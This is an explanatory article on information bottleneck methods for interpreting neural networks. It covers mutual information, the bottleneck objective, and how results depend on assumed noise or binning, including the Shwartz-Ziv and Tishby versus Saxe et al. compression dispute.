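# Information bottleneck methods for interpreting neural networks, and their dependence on assumed noise

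## Mutual information and the information bottleneck objective

Information bottleneck methods are techniques for explaining what a trained neural network does with its input. They measure, in bits, how much information a part of the network carries about the input or the answer. That part can be a layer, the portion of a layer that corresponds to one region of an image, or a single component of a language model. The name and central formula come from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), a short paper about signals in general, with speech as its main example. Researchers applied the formula to deep neural networks about fifteen years later.

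A neural network computes an answer Y from an input X in stages called layers. X might be the pixels of a photograph and Y the name of the object in it. Each layer consists of many simple units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) describes the standard design, in which a unit multiplies every activation of the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The activations of a layer together form its representation, T. Since each layer in this design takes input only from the one before it, anything the later layers use from the photograph must pass through T.

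### Information in bits

The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about X before anyone has looked at anything else. For a uniform choice among eight possibilities it is 3 bits, the number of yes/no questions it takes to find the right one. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference:

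I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The mutual information between X and T is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when X and T are independent. Invertible changes to T, such as doubling every activation or relabelling the values, do not affect it.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is zero only when the two coincide. Mutual information is itself an average of KL divergences, an identity that Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use throughout:

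I(X;T) = average over inputs x of KL( p(t|x) ‖ p(t) )

Here p(t|x) is the distribution of the representation for one input, and p(t) is its distribution over all inputs. If knowing the input hardly changes the distribution of T, then T carries little information about X. Practical methods tend to start from this second form because it gives a value for each input before averaging. However, it also requires p(t), which is usually impossible to compute for a real network.

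If a later layer T′ depends on the input only through T, then T′ cannot carry more information than T does about the input or the answer Y. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds whether the step from T to T′ is deterministic or random. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that information about Y lost in one layer is lost to all later ones. Achille and Soatto note that in architectures with skip connections, the inequality applies to whole blocks of layers but not necessarily to each layer in turn.

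The inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about the label Y than the raw photograph does. If the objective measured only information about Y, no representation would score higher than the untouched input. The objective must therefore also penalize representations that keep everything.

### The objective

Tishby and colleagues developed the information bottleneck from the classical theory of lossy compression, which finds the fewest bits needed to encode a signal with an acceptable level of distortion. That theory requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is and therefore determines which features of the signal matter. Nobody knows the right distortion function for speech, and choosing one arbitrarily means selecting features arbitrarily. Tishby and colleagues instead used a second variable, Y, to define relevance. If Y is the transcript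 of a recording, the relevant information is whatever helps predict the words, but this changes if Y is the speaker's identity.

The information bottleneck objective is then to choose T so as to maximise

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)

The optimization is over all rules p(t|x) for producing T from X, including random ones, and T may depend on Y only through X. With weight β, an extra bit about X is worth keeping only if it adds more than β bits about Y. Since T can never hold more information about Y than about X, no T does better than a constant when β is 1 or more.

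Papers differ on which term β multiplies. The original version minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), so a large β means a detailed representation. The form above follows *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), whose β is the reciprocal of the original one, so a large β means heavy compression.

The use of mutual information to measure both compression and relevance is open to question. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, remarks that intuition seems to have motivated the choice, and that a connection to a well-posed coding problem appeared only later. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe that problem in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. A sender sees X, a noisy view of a hidden source Y, and transmits a compressed message. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and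 its loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest transmission rate that keeps the average loss under a limit is the solution of the bottleneck problem. This gives the quantity an operational meaning, but for a sender and a receiver who may encode long sequences at once, a setting quite different from a single pass through a network.

The objective favors representations with two properties from statistics, sufficiency and minimality. A representation T is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;T). *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) explains intuitively that a minimal sufficient representation sorts the inputs into as few groups as possible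 without losing information about Y. As β approaches zero from above, the objective selects representations with both properties. Larger values of β trade some sufficiency for more compression.

### A worked example

Let X be a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and let Y be its parity, odd or even. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. Five candidates for T compare as follows.

| T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
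|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | 3 | 1 | 1 − 3β |
| Remainder of X after division by 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2β |
| Parity of X | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Whether X is greater than 4 | 1 | 0 | −β |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are sufficient, and only parity is also minimal. Parity beats the full copy for any β above 0 and the constant for any β below 1. The KL form gives the same numbers. Learning that X = 5 raises the probability of odd parity from 1/2 to 1, so the divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. For the full copy, the probability of the value 5 rises from 1/8 to 1, so the divergence is 3 bits.

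The example is tidy partly because X completely determines Y. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that in this case a plain copy of Y is optimal for every β from 0 to 1. At β = 0 a full copy of X is equally good, since retained information is not penalized, and at β = 1 a constant is equally good. Varying β therefore gives back the label each time instead of a series of increasingly coarse summaries. They argue that most real classification datasets are like this, if only because each image occurs once, with one label. For an image classifier, then, the ideal representation by this standard is the name of the class, which explains little about how the network works.

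When the input leaves the answer partly open, a real trade-off appears. Keep the same X, but let Y be the parity only for 1 to 4 and a coin toss for 5 to 8. X now carries half a bit about Y. The minimal sufficient T has three groups (small odd, small even, large) and costs 1.5 bits, so at β = 0.2 it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Now make T slightly unreliable, so that one time in ten it files a small number under "large". I(T;Y) falls to 0.45 bits, but I(X;T) falls further, to about 1.21, and the score rises to about 0.208. The blurred summary wins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy make the general point that random mappings can do strictly better than deterministic ones, and the exact solution that Tishby and colleagues derived has the randomness built in:

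p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp( −KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ) / β )

The probability of assigning an input to a given summary falls as the distributions of Y given each diverge, and it falls more slowly when β is high. In this original setting, the optimisation determines how much noise the assignment contains. The iterative procedure for finding the solution needs finite sets of values and a known joint distribution of X and Y, and a photograph classifier provides neither.

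Alemi and colleagues avoided this problem by using bounds that a network can optimise during training. They trained classifiers with a noisy layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. When β rose above roughly 0.01, the information between image and representation fell below 3.3 bits and the error rate rose sharply, much as one would expect from the parity arithmetic. The error rate was lowest at weaker compression, when the representation retained between 10 and 100 bits. That range is an upper bound, so the true amount may be smaller, but it suggests that their best classifiers retained well more information than the minimum needed.

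### What the objective promises as an explanation

The first attraction of mutual information is that it is measured in bits, so one can compare how much information a layer with thousands of units and a layer with ten each retain. Bits also allow comparisons between parts of an image. Attribution methods score each part of an input for its share in the output, and Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, count it as an advantage of their method that bits give these scores an absolute frame of reference.

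The objective also comes with an exact division of what a representation holds. Because T depends on Y only through X,

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y)

where the last term is the information T carries about the input beyond what the answer already reveals. For the full copy of X in the parity example this reads 3 = 1 + 2: one relevant bit and two irrelevant ones. For a sufficient representation, Achille and Soatto prove that this surplus is a ceiling on how much T can hold about any nuisance, meaning anything that affects the input and is independent of the answer, such as the position of an object in the frame. Some later variants penalise the surplus directly. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), which sets the competing objectives side by side, lists Fischer's Conditional Entropy Bottleneck as one that charges only for I(X;T|Y).

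Users also don't have to guess beforehand what a layer represents. Alemi and colleagues say their method could find the irrelevant parts of the input by itself, whereas an earlier method required the user to specify what to ignore.

The analyst no longer has to pick features but still has to pick Y. This choice matters whenever the network makes mistakes, because the correct label and the network's own output then differ. A bottleneck measurement can also establish that a layer has dropped two bits of the input without showing which two. Parity and "greater than 4", for example, each carry one bit about X, and only a comparison with Y distinguishes them.

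Researchers have applied the objective to trained networks both to measure whole layers and to score individual parts by how much of each must be kept. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed describing any network by the pair I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked those pairs through training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Schulz and colleagues score image regions. They replace activations with noise wherever the network doesn't need them, and a region's score is the number of bits the network still needs from it to reach its answer.

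Both uses need a distribution p(t|x) with some spread. In the 1999 paper the optimisation supplied that spread, and Alemi and colleagues trained their networks with noise from the start. Most trained networks have neither, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. This causes no problem with the eight whole numbers in the table, but with continuous activations I(X;T) is generally infinite or constant. Kolchinsky and colleagues advise using a noisy or rounded version of the activations to get a finite value.

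## Why information is infinite or constant in a network without noise

In a deterministic network, the input X fixes a layer's activations T exactly, so H(T|X) = 0. The information the layer carries about the input is therefore I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T), the entropy of its activations. Entropy depends on how often each distinct value occurs, not on how far apart the values are, so activations of 0.5 and 0.5000001 count as two different values, just as 0 and 1 do.

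### Continuous inputs

Suppose a unit computes T = tanh(X), where X is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because tanh always increases, each value of T comes from exactly one X. If we round X to k binary digits, there are 2^k equally likely results, and T determines which one occurred, so it provides k bits of information about the rounded X. Each additional digit adds one bit, without limit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state that mutual information is, in general, the limit of the values obtained by finer and finer rounding, so here it is infinite. The KL form also gives infinity. In the parity example, the full copy raised a probability from 1/8 to 1, but for a continuous T each exact value starts with probability zero, and the ratio of 1 to 0 has no finite logarithm.

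The argument for a whole layer takes a few more steps. Suppose the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous and strictly monotone (always rising), like tanh or the similar sigmoid. Suppose also that the layers never get wider. Almost any choice of weights then turns a continuous input into continuous weighted sums. The exceptions, such as setting every weight to zero, have probability zero if the weights come from a continuous random distribution. The activation function stretches or squeezes each sum without merging any two values, so T is continuous too. Since T is a function of X, the input carries at least as much information about T as T carries about itself, and for a continuous variable that amount is infinite:

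I(X;T) ≥ I(T;T) = ∞

This argument fails when a layer is wider than its input. If two units take the same single number as input, their activations trace a curve in the plane as that number varies. A curve has no area, so the pair of activations has no density in the plane, and T is not continuous in the sense the argument requires. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a theorem that covers this case. The theorem requires only that part of the input distribution has a well-behaved density. It applies to activation functions with a continuous, strictly positive derivative, and to those that stretch or shrink distances by at most a fixed factor. Leaky ReLU, which passes positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, is in the second group. For all of these functions,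 I(X;T) is infinite in every hidden layer for almost all weights.

Amjad and Geiger's proof uses correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the chance that two random draws land within distance r of each other falls as r shrinks. If T took only a few separate values, two draws would often coincide exactly, and the dimension would be zero. They show that if the dimension is positive at the input, it stays positive through every layer, which makes the entropy infinite.

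With continuous inputs, I(X;T) can be infinite even when the layer discards part of the input. For example, if X consists of two independent continuous numbers and T copies only one of them, I(X;T) is infinite, just as it would be if T copied both. I(X;T) therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though the difference is obvious from the weights.

### Finite datasets

Researchers usually avoid infinite information by treating X as a uniform choice among the n items in a dataset. This caps the information at H(X) = log₂ n, but almost every network reaches the cap.

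A unit in the first layer gives two different inputs the same weighted sum only if its weights exactly cancel the difference between them. The weights that do this form a flat slice with no volume in the space of all possible weights, like a plane in a room. A dataset of n items has only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and that many slices together still have no volume. So for almost all weights the sums are distinct, a strictly monotone activation function keeps them distinct, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. T therefore identifies the input, so I(X;T) = log₂ n and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) at every layer, both before and after training.

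Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, checked this on the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used, whose dataset has 4,096 inputs. They rounded the activations into bins and computed the information between the inputs and the binned activations throughout training. With large bins, this value changed during training, but as the bins shrank, it approached a constant log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits (8.3 in the natural-logarithm units of their plot). The changes in such plots therefore cannot be changes in the exact I(X;T), whether or not networks compress their inputs during training, a claim that *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* disputes.

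Pixels take a limited number of levels, so the set of possible images is finite, and a dataset is only a sample of it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) treats pixels as continuous because this set is so large. If they are treated as discrete instead, the images have finite entropy, and the exact value of I(X;T) changes only when two images that had different activations come to share them, or when two that shared activations come to differ. Geiger calls the estimation of I(X;T) in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile". Amjad and Geiger similarly argue that in the continuous case, where the true value is known to be infinite, an estimate reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about that value.

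Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed to describe each layer by a pair of values. For a finite dataset and strictly monotone activation functions, this pair is therefore the same for almost every layer of almost every network.

### ReLU and step functions

The activation function ReLU returns the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is not strictly monotone, since it maps all negative sums to zero, so a ReLU layer can lose information. I(X;T) can still be infinite, however. If X is standard normal and T = ReLU(X), then T is zero half the time and equals X the other half, which is enough to make the information infinite.

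A finite value requires the activations to fall on separate points, which can happen when the possible inputs themselves fall into separate groups. Amjad and Geiger give an example with two ReLU units, whose difference forms a ramp:

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b)

Suppose a network's output T is 0 for inputs X up to a, rises steadily to b as the input goes from a to a + b, and then stays at b. Let b = 0.2, and let the inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1, with half the probability in each interval. For any a between 0.25 and 0.55, the ramp lies entirely in the gap between the intervals, so the output has two possible values and I(X;T) is 1 bit. At a = 0.7, the ramp overlaps the upper interval, so a range of inputs produces a continuous range of outputs and the information is infinite. With a finite dataset, the information is finite for every a, but it still changes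 in jumps as inputs start or stop sharing an output.

A step function outputs only 0 or 1, so a layer of k such units has at most 2^k activation patterns and carries at most k bits. The exact information is therefore finite, and it can differ between layers. Geiger considers information measurements unproblematic, provided the estimator is accurate, for networks with finitely many activation values, networks that contain genuine randomness, and representations that consist only of the predicted class. However, the information is still piecewise constant in the weights. Amjad and Geiger object that this gives an optimiser no slope to follow during training. Comparing two trained networks raises a milder version of the problem, since large differences in the weights may leave the information unchanged.

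In practice, ReLU networks tend to behave more like networks with strictly monotone activation functions. Two images have identical activations only if every unit whose weighted input differs between them outputs zero for both. Geiger expects most networks to give each item in a dataset distinct activations, because datasets are small compared with the space of possible inputs and most activation functions are strictly increasing over part of their domain.

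### Reversible networks

Invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged because of the data processing inequality. If φ is invertible, φ(T) cannot carry more information about X than T does, because it is computed from T. But T can also be computed from φ(T), so T cannot carry more than φ(T) does, and the two amounts must be equal. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) lists this invariance and the data processing inequality together.

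This invariance is useful for measuring a physical signal, since the result shouldn't depend on the choice of units, but it is a serious limitation for explaining a network. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) demonstrate this in *i-RevNet* with an image classifier that is reversible by construction. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and x̃. It passes on x̃, unchanged except for a reversible reshuffling, and replaces x with x + F(x̃), where F is an ordinary stack of layers. To undo the block, one recovers x̃, computes F(x̃) again and subtracts it, so F itself need not be invertible. The network discards no information until the final stage, which averages over positions and projects onto the classes, so I(X;T) is the same at every block before that stage.

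The network nevertheless classifies well. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with 181 million parameters had an error rate of 24.7 percent, the same as ResNet, a standard network with 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7 percent. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that images of the same class move closer together in deeper layers, and that the classes become easier to separate with a linear rule. An explanation of the classifier should arguably describe this gradual reorganisation, but the exact mutual information does not reflect it.

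Jacobsen and colleagues note that the same construction appears in cryptography, where it is called a Feistel cipher. The cipher scrambles messages and i-RevNet classifies photographs, but both are reversible, so they preserve all the information about their input. They differ in how easy that information is to read, which the cipher makes harder and i-RevNet makes easier.

Amjad and Geiger construct pairs of small networks to show other differences that the objective doesn't capture. In one pair, both networks keep the same information about the input and all of the information about the class, but a single threshold separates the classes in one network's output, while the other's output needs a more complex rule. In another pair, each network is a single ReLU unit with two input features. One unit adds the features, and the other uses only the second, which separates the classes by a wide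 margin. The unit that uses only the second feature still classifies correctly after a small disturbance that makes the other unit misclassify, yet the objective has the same value for both. Amjad and Geiger conclude that without some modification the framework supports no claims about a deterministic network's robustness or the simplicity of its representations.

### When the input determines the answer

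Kolchinsky and colleagues describe three other difficulties, which arise whenever Y is a function of X. They stress that these are unrelated to infinite information, so they would remain even if I(X;T) were finite. Y is a function of X in most classification datasets, and also in any analysis that takes Y to be the class a deterministic network predicts, even when the prediction is wrong.

When X determines the label Y, every β strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same solution, a copy of the label. If the highest possible I(T;Y) is plotted against I(X;T), the curve rises with a slope of exactly 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), then stays flat. The objective selects the points where the slope equals β, and every value between 0 and 1 selects the corner where the slope drops from 1 to 0. On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks with a noisy two-unit layer and found only three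 kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and complete collapse. The collapse came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attributed to imperfect optimisation. An analyst who raised β step by step would therefore see all the irrelevant information disappear at once, followed by the information about the label, rather than a gradual loss starting with the least important information.

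Penalising the square of I(X;T) solves this particular problem. The penalty then becomes steeper as T retains more information about X, so each β selects a single point on the curve. With this change, the MNIST networks produced 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as β increased.

The intermediate solutions were not very enlightening, though, and they illustrate that an optimal score is no evidence that a summary follows meaningful divisions in the data. A T that equals the correct label with probability α and is otherwise blank carries α·H(Y) bits about the input and the same number about the label. It is therefore optimal, and α can be chosen to match any point on the rising part of the curve. A compressed summary of ImageNet that groups border collies with golden retrievers scores no higher under the objective than a label that is sometimes missing. In one MNIST run with three clusters, the digits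 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

Both results concern the optimal representation among all possible ones. A method that can only add noise to an existing network's activations searches a much smaller set, which may not include a representation that simply copies the label. Such a method can produce graded results, but the grading then depends on what information the noise can remove as well as on the objective.

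The remaining difficulty is that I(T;Y) cannot show where in an accurate classifier the class becomes easy to read off. If a network classifies every item in a dataset correctly, its last hidden layer determines Y and therefore carries the full H(Y). By the data processing inequality, so do every earlier layer and the raw pixels. I(T;Y) is therefore the same at every layer, even if the layers retain different amounts of information about X. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported a trade-off in which later layers lose some information about Y in return for compression, but they used an artificial task with deliberately noisy labels.

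Kolchinsky and colleagues show that all three results still hold approximately when the labels are slightly noisy. If Y departs from a function of X by a small amount ε, the error is of order −ε log ε.

### Adding noise

The standard remedy for infinite or constant information is to measure I(X; T + noise) instead of I(X; T). The noise blurs differences smaller than its own scale, so the fine digits of an activation no longer count. If the noise is independent of the input, I(X; T + noise) equals the entropy of the noisy activations minus the entropy of the noise.

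The smallest possible network shows what this does. Let x be standard normal, let the first layer compute h = w·x for some positive weight w, and let the next layer divide by w. The output is x whatever w is, so the network's function never changes. Now add normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to h. The noisy activation is normal with variance w² + 0.01, the noise alone has variance 0.01, and the entropy of a normal variable with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v). Subtracting gives

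I = ½ log₂(1 + w²/0.01)

The table compares this with the result of adding the same noise to the next layer's activation instead.

| w | Bits with noise on h | Bits with noise on the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 6.64 | 3.33 |

Goldfeld and colleagues interpret such numbers as roughly the logarithm of how many groups of activations remain distinguishable under the noise. By that interpretation, h has about 100 distinguishable levels when w = 10 and fewer than two when w = 0.1, although it gives the next layer enough information in both cases. Changing w only changes the units of h, which would not affect the exact mutual information. It affects the noisy version because the activation grows or shrinks while the noise stays the same size. Making the noise ten times smaller has the same effect as making w ten times larger.

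Binning behaves the same way. Geiger observes that enlarging the bins is equivalent to shrinking the layer, and that the width of added noise has much the same effect as bin size. He illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, where the same activations can give very different estimates of I(X;T). The estimate is 2 bits if each class falls into its own bin, drops to almost zero if the bins are large enough to hold nearly all the points, and approaches log₂ 512 = 9 bits if the bins are very small.

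The top row of the table also violates the data processing inequality. The next layer computes its activation from h alone, yet it appears to hold 3.33 bits about the input when h holds only 0.5. This happens because the two measurements use separate noise, which exists only in the analysis and never passes from one layer to the next. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei make the same criticism of binning, arguing that rounding only for measurement loses both the inequality between layers and the invariance to changes of units.

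Goldfeld and colleagues restore the inequality by adding independent normal noise to the output of every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement, and passing the noisy activations on to the next layer. In the small example with w = 0.1, both layers would then carry 0.5 bits. This measurement is consistent, but it describes a different network from the original. Dividing by w magnifies the noise tenfold, so the network would output x plus noise as large as x itself, instead of x alone.

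How much a noisy network differs from one without noise depends on the noise level. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained noisy classifiers on MNIST, a network without noise made about 50 validation errors, as did networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. The internal representations under small noise also resembled those of the deterministic network. This is decent evidence that a noisy network can stand in for an ordinary one. It does not settle which noise level to use, because 0.05 and 0.1 did equally well but give different amounts of information (4.32 and 3.33 bits for w = 1 in the example above). Goldfeld and colleagues recommend tuning the level for accuracy on held-out data, but they sometimes use more noise than this tuning would select because estimating the information under small noise takes too much computation.

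An analyst could instead match the noise to each activation's variance, which would remove the dependence on w in this example. But no choice of noise can restore invariance to every invertible map and still distinguish between layers. If two layers each produce a distinct activation vector for every item in a dataset, then each layer's activations determine the other's, so an invertible map connects them. Any measure that is unchanged by invertible maps, whether or not it is mutual information, must therefore have the same value for both layers.

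Without noise, the exact mutual information is the same for every layer that keeps the inputs distinct, so it cannot distinguish between those layers. A measure that can distinguish them must depend on something that invertible maps can change, such as the distances between activations. Adding noise creates this dependence, which Amjad and Geiger consider a benefit because it can lead the objective to favour representations whose classes are far apart. But the noise model also sets the scale on which a distance is large or small.

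## Measuring whole layers with binning or added noise

The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is one point, which moves as training changes the weights. Researchers hoped to learn from these paths how training changes a representation. For an ordinary network, however, the exact coordinates are infinite or constant, so any path that moves also depends on a choice of bins or noise. The long dispute about the information plane is mostly about which features of the paths come from the network and which come from that choice.

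### The fitting and compression phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby started the dispute with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They used a task with only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to list in full. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits, which stand for 12 points spread over a sphere. The label, 0 or 1, depends only on properties of the pattern that don't change when the sphere is rotated. The inputs fall into 64 groups, with those in the same group being rotations of one another, and a representation only needs to keep the group to predict the label.

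The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with tanh activations in all but the final layer. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. To measure the layers, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran all 4,096 inputs through the network and sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. A layer's state is then a list of bin numbers, one per unit. Because the input determines this list, the binned I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. It is 12 bits if every input produces a different list, and 1 bit if half the inputs share one list and the other half share another.

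Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training samples. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the label rose. Over thousands of further epochs, their information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and considered it their main result because the training procedure was not explicitly designed to produce it.

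Their explanation relied on another change, about 350 epochs into training. Before that point, different batches pulled the weights in roughly the same direction. Afterwards, the average pull was small compared with the differences between batches, and the weights wandered almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, which also maximises the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer is known. They believed the resulting compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, which is learning patterns in the training sample that don't hold for new data.

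They also concluded that attempts to interpret single weights or units "can be meaningless", because the 50 networks ended up at nearly the same points in the plane with very different weights. This follows only if two layers at the same point are equivalent for the purposes of explanation. The reversible classifiers in the previous section are a reason to doubt that, since all their blocks have the same I(X;T) but the classes become steadily easier to separate in later blocks.

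The evidence was also narrow. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found similar paths for a second small artificial task, but on MNIST they checked only for the change in the gradients that update the weights, and inferred that compression would follow. Even on the original task, compression did not always help. When they trained on 5 percent of the inputs instead of 85 percent, it also removed a good deal of information about the label.

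### How saturation produces compression

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, using the original code, and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they set 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations reached during training. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. In a larger network trained on MNIST, the tanh version compressed, while the ReLU version compressed only in its final layer, which used sigmoid units.

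To see why, suppose a single unit computes tanh(wX) from a standard normal input X, and w grows during training. Saxe and colleagues worked this out with 30 bins, but four bins of width 0.5 have the same effect. The middle column of the table gives the information for those four bins, and the last column gives it for bins of width 1 applied to the weighted sum wX, before tanh.

| w | Bits with equal bins for the activation | Bits with equal bins for wX |
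|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 5.37 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 8.69 |

When w is 0.1, all activations lie close to zero and fall into the two middle bins. When w is 1, they spread over all four bins. For large w, tanh saturates, so nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and the binned value reveals little more than the sign of X. The column that bins tanh(wX) therefore shows compression, while the column that bins wX shows steady growth. Each value of tanh(wX) corresponds to exactly one value of wX, so both columns round the same activation and differ only in where the bin edges lie.

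The rise in w is more or less unavoidable. With small weights, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network of tanh units can compute only linear functions. For the network to learn anything more complicated, training has to enlarge the weights until some units saturate. A tanh network with equal bins will therefore tend to show a compression phase whatever else it learns. In a ReLU unit, by contrast, half of the normally distributed inputs give zero, while the other half spread over more and more bins as w grows.

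In an appendix about noise assumptions, Saxe and colleagues applied the alternative binning, with bin edges evenly spaced in the weighted sum, to the full tanh network. Compression disappeared from most layers. They also measured the network with no binning beyond the computer's own number format, and most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost information. This small loss happened at the end of training, when some activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored them as the same number. It was the only compression in these experiments that occurred in the network's own arithmetic.

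### Randomness and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues separated the theory into three claims: training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, compression causes good generalisation (accuracy on new data), and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. The ReLU results are evidence against the first claim as a general rule.

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" tested the role of randomness by training networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the random choice of batches. The tanh networks compressed as before. The change in the gradients also occurred in ReLU and linear networks, which did not compress. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering makes the final weights vary between training runs, whereas H(X|T) is the uncertainty about an input to one network with fixed weights. Maximising the variation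 in the weights need not maximise H(X|T).

To study generalisation, they used linear networks, whose mutual information has an exact formula once the analyst adds Gaussian noise (here with variance 1). Depending on the amount of training data and noise in the task, these networks either generalised well or overfitted badly, but they did not compress in either case. Tanh networks trained on 30 percent of the original dataset compressed while they overfitted. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation in these experiments, which is fairly strong evidence against a simple causal link.

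A further experiment by Saxe and colleagues explains why the idea of compression is still intuitively appealing. In their task, 30 inputs mattered and 70 were noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but total information about the input, I(X;T), did not fall, so it did not reflect this change. The network learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs at the same time as it learned the task.

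Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed these findings during the paper's public review. In their reply, quoted by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, they wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that shows both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU example and saw both phases. Of the studies in Geiger's review, Lorenzen and colleagues count six that found compression, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. One of the six negative studies, by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alemi, examined infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

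For a network without noise, there is no correct finite value to estimate until someone specifies the noise or the bins. The objection about estimation assumes that there is. Two analysts who specify the noise or bins differently can both be right, because they are measuring different quantities. Saxe and colleagues make this point with their linear networks, where the calculation is exact but the result still depends on the noise they assumed.

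### What the estimators assume

With fixed bins, the analyst chooses the number of bins and their range. A layer of d units with m bins per unit can carry at most d·log₂ m bits, so the limit for the two-unit layer of the original network was 9.8 bits with 30 bins. Lorenzen and colleagues measured the same kinds of network with 30, 100 and 256 bins. For tanh, the measured information increased with the number of bins, though the phases stayed visible in the layers that could still be distinguished. For ReLU, the results with 30 bins violated the data processing inequality, because some later layers appeared to hold more information about the label than earlier ones.

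The range is a problem mainly for activation functions without an upper limit. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one range covers all of training, as in Saxe and colleagues' experiments, the activations of some layers at some epochs all fall into the lowest bin.

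They choose new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. Doubling all the activations in a layer then doubles the bin edges too and leaves the result unchanged, so the result no longer depends on the scale of the activations, as it did in the example at the end of the previous section. But a layer with one unit and no repeated activations always scores log₂ m bits, however its activations are spread, because the method puts the same number in each bin. With several units, the score can vary because it depends on how their bin numbers combine.

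A kernel density estimate replaces the bins with noise. The analyst imagines normal noise of variance σ² added to every activation, so that each of the n inputs becomes a blurred ball around its activation vector h. No simple formula exists for the information in such a mixture, but Saxe and colleagues used an upper bound:

I(X;T) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² ) ]

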